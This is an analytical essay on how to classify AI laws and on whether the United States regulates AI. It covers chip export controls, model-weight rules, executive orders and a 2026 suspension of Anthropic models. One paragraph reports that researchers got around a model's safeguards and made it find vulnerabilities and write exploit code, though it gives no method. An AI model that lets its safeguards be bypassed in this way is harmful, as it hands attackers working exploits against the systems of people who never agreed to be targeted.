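Fritz and Giardini (2024) proposed a "common language" for AI laws in *Handbook for the Mapping of AI Rules*, a year before Alanoca's team published its FAccT paper, which does not cite the handbook. Their taxonomy classifies individual requirements and the organisations that must meet them. Global Trade Alert published results from applying it, which showed that governments often pursue the same OECD principle through different requirements, and that even the same requirement can differ in its details. A label such as "ex ante" hides these differences. The FAccT taxonomy is quicker to read, though, and also covers who took part in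 making the law.

The 2026 framework from Prabhakar and colleagues addresses some of the FAccT paper's problems. It assesses all of a country's relevant official documents up to a stated date, because a score based on one executive order would miss later changes and rules made elsewhere. It has 25 criteria, scores their components from 1 to 5, and keeps a rule's legal force separate from how detailed it is. That makes it slower to apply. Prabhakar and colleagues also have not yet tested whether different evaluators reach the same scores, so the problem of coder agreement remains.

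There is little sign so far that others have adopted Alanoca's taxonomy, and no lawmaker or outside researcher is known to have applied its eleven metrics to a law. The paper's funder publicised it in the Berkman Klein Center's *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), and Alanoca, Gur-Arieh and Zick presented it to privacy professionals in Boston that September. Ford, Rane and Leavy cite it in *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026) for the point that jurisdictions take different approaches. They built a system that answers questions about 242 AI policy documents but did not use the metrics to organise it.

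## The argument that the United States does regulate AI

Five months after the taxonomy paper, Alanoca and Maroussia Lévesque published a related argument in a newspaper article, *Don't be fooled. The US is regulating AI*. The article, which appeared in *The Guardian* on 23 October 2025, argues that the US government leaves applications such as chatbots alone but intervenes heavily in the technology underneath them, above all in chips.

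Lévesque was then finishing a doctorate at Harvard Law School. Her CV lists her as now an assistant professor of law and AI at Queen's University in Canada (Lévesque, 2026). She already knew the taxonomy team well, having run an AI governance working group with Zick and Gur-Arieh from 2020 to 2025, according to her Berkman Klein Center profile. Her CV also lists a 2025 paper called *Full-Stack AI Regulation*, so the central idea of the joint article may owe more to her than to Alanoca.

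### Chips, weights and deals

The "stack" in that title is the set of layers an AI product depends on. Alanoca and Lévesque divide it into the hardware in data centres, the models that run on that hardware and the applications people use. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) sorts relationships in the AI industry into the same three categories, plus others for security and governance. The division matters because a government can control one layer while ignoring another. Someone who looks only at applications will find the AI Act in Europe and no similar law in the United States.

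Export controls on chips are the article's best example of US AI regulation. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Exporters who break them risk fines and prison.

Model weights are a weaker example. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. This rule would have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for close allies. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration said it would scrap the rule and not enforce it, so the control on weights hardly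 operated.

President Trump kept export controls on chips but also used them as bargaining tools. In May 2025 his administration agreed on a partnership that would let the United Arab Emirates buy large numbers of advanced American chips. That August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licences. These deals affect who can build AI and where. They are harder to defend as security measures, since giving the US government a share of the revenue does not reduce any danger from China having the chips.

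*Don’t be fooled. The US is regulating AI*, the Berkman Klein Center's short summary of the article, quotes its claim that both administrations "have a track record of heavily shaping AI systems in their own way", which the examples support.

Alanoca and Lévesque then place American policy in a history of three waves of AI regulation. The first wave, led by the EU, dealt with applications and harms to society such as discrimination and surveillance. The second, led by the United States and China, deals with the building blocks of AI and is mainly about national security. In the third, countries address both sets of concerns.

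The three waves work better as kinds of regulation than as periods, because events did not follow such a neat sequence. The United States restricted chips well before the EU adopted the AI Act, which by then also covered general-purpose models.

The article also says that research shows the third, hybrid approach works better. The research is probably Lévesque's *Full-Stack AI Regulation*, which her CV lists as still under peer review. The taxonomy paper is another candidate, but it uses "hybrid" to mean rules that cover both uses and types of model, and it has no data on whether such rules work. For now, the claim is best read as the authors' own view.

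### Does this count as regulation?

Export controls decide who may have a technology but do little to make it safe for the people who use it. A rule that keeps a chip out of Shanghai puts no duty on an American company whose hiring software rejects disabled applicants. The article accepts much of this, since it criticises Washington for acting on security but not on harms to society, and its case is therefore narrower than its title suggests.

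People who say the United States is deregulating AI usually mean applications or safety duties on developers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) criticises the belief that a country can become more secure by dismantling safety oversight to win the AI race. Trump's first year back in office fits that description fairly well. He revoked Biden's reporting duties for the largest models but still controlled chips. The article therefore refutes the claim that Washington keeps out of AI altogether, which is easier to refute than Abiri's.

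It also slightly understates how much the federal government regulates AI applications. Older laws on fraud and discrimination still apply to AI products. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Calling the US approach "hands-off" is fair in comparison with Europe, but it isn't literally true.

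Not everyone agrees that regulating the building blocks is the right approach, either. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that generative AI is too general and adaptable to be a good target for rules, which is a reason to regulate particular uses instead.

In the taxonomy paper, Alanoca objected to loose use of the term "AI regulation" and said she would keep to binding instruments, but in the article she and Lévesque also count trade policy as regulation. The two positions are only partly compatible. Export controls easily meet the taxonomy's standard, because they are binding, carry penalties and apply before a sale. They would also fit its category of technology-focused rules. The article exposes a gap in the paper, which used Executive Order 14110 to represent the United States and so had no entry for the chip controls, probably the most forceful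 AI rules the country had.

The chip deals fail the test because the agreement with the Emirates is diplomacy and the revenue share was a bargain with two companies rather than a general rule that others could read and follow. If the article had claimed only that the United States has hard law on chips, it would have matched the taxonomy paper. By including the deals, it uses "regulation" too broadly, much as governments do when they apply the word to voluntary guidance.

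### Tests since the article appeared

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic had released the model in two versions on 9 June: Fable 5 for the general public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations doing defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either version, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Nextgov reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) that this also affected the National Security Agency (NSA), which was using Mythos.

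The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said its tests showed that weaker models, including some from competitors, could do the same. The company had an interest in saying so, but Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook who organised an open letter against the ban, made much the same point to Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*.

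The government let around 100 organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to watch for security problems and fix them, to work on standards for later models and to tell the government about malicious use, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

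This is strong evidence for Alanoca and Lévesque's main point. An administration that objects to "overly burdensome regulation" took a leading AI product off the market in three days without any new statute. The episode also undermines their distinction between layers, because an order about a model left the public without a chatbot. It weakens the objection that export controls don't affect users at home, although the government was worried about cyberattacks, not bias or consumer protection.

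The order doesn't fit the taxonomy well. It was binding, so it wasn't soft law. It came after release but before any publicly known harm, so it was neither ex ante nor ex post in the paper's sense. It also applied to a single company. Stamos called it "vibes-based regulation". He said that when the aviation regulator grounds a Boeing plane, Boeing knows why and what it must do to fly again, whereas Anthropic had no written standard to meet.

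Ten days before the ban, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, the voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to advanced models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. As written, it counts against the article's argument that the United States does regulate AI.

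In practice, the voluntary scheme is hard to separate from the forced suspension, because a company that has just seen a competitor's newest product suspended has good reason to volunteer. In late June OpenAI limited access to three GPT-5.6 models after talks with officials, but said it did not want government reviews to become the long-term default. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the suspension might affect companies' compliance and future policy. It also saw the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. That fits the article's account of a second wave concerned with national security.

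Federal pressure on the states is the best evidence against this argument. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), that directed the Attorney General to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. It also required officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state rules, except those on child safety or a state's own use of AI.

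An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one depends on courts, funding and Congress. It still plainly aims to deregulate AI applications, the layer where, according to the article, the federal government does least. If it succeeds, Americans will have fewer rules on AI applications than when the article came out. The order could also lead to one new federal rule, because it told the communications regulator to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models.

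Congress could change how the United States regulates AI. In November, Londono (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that members of the new Congress wanted heavier AI regulation, but that any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

### Formal law and informal pressure

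Observers who count laws reach a different conclusion from Alanoca and Lévesque. Cullen International, which tracks regulation, compared 14 jurisdictions and found that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI regulation and discourages state rules. Of the other 13, four had adopted or proposed comprehensive laws, five had binding duties through amendments or secondary legislation, and four relied only on voluntary schemes. Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026), in *A question of style?*, likewise call the federal approach piecemeal and voluntary.

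In *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation*, published on Marginal Revolution in March 2026, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that the United States regulates AI "off the books". He says that the major AI companies keep national security officials informed about their progress. In his account, the companies expect that an alarming product would lead those officials to warn the president and Congress, and that stricter rules would follow, so they try to release products that look reasonably safe. Cowen cites no documents and relies on a "general sense within the AI industry", though OpenAI's caution in June is the kind of behaviour he describes.

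Cullen and Cowen can both be right. Cullen looks for binding rules on matters such as prohibited practices, high-risk uses and generative models, so a quiet conversation with an intelligence agency would not count. The chip controls fit neither account fully, because they are formal law but not the kind Cullen looks for.

Cowen also predicted that the arrangement could not last, because someone would eventually demand a formal answer about what is allowed. Anthropic did so within four months. After the controls ended, it called for rules "codified in strong regulation" that apply equally to all developers of the most advanced models.

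Cowen disagrees with Alanoca and Lévesque most about secrecy. He thought a dispute between the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, and Anthropic should have been settled privately, and he trusts national security officials to understand AI better than Congress does. Alanoca and Lévesque want governments to be open about how and why they intervene. This is the most persuasive part of their *Guardian* article, and it doesn't depend on how one defines regulation. People can't judge whether a chip deal or a ban on a model was justified without knowing the reasons for it.

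Federal policy has since become less open in one important respect, because the tests that determine which models the voluntary scheme covers are classified under Executive Order 14409. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. It also warns that the government invites regulatory capture by having no public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. It recommends that independent, federally funded research centres run the tests and that the government's standards institute publish the criteria.

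Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that Washington keeps governing AI with shortcuts and with laws written for other purposes. They want a bigger change, with Congress rebuilding the system and creating a new expert agency. The Anthropic ban illustrates their point, because for 18 days a power over exports determined whether Americans could use a chatbot.
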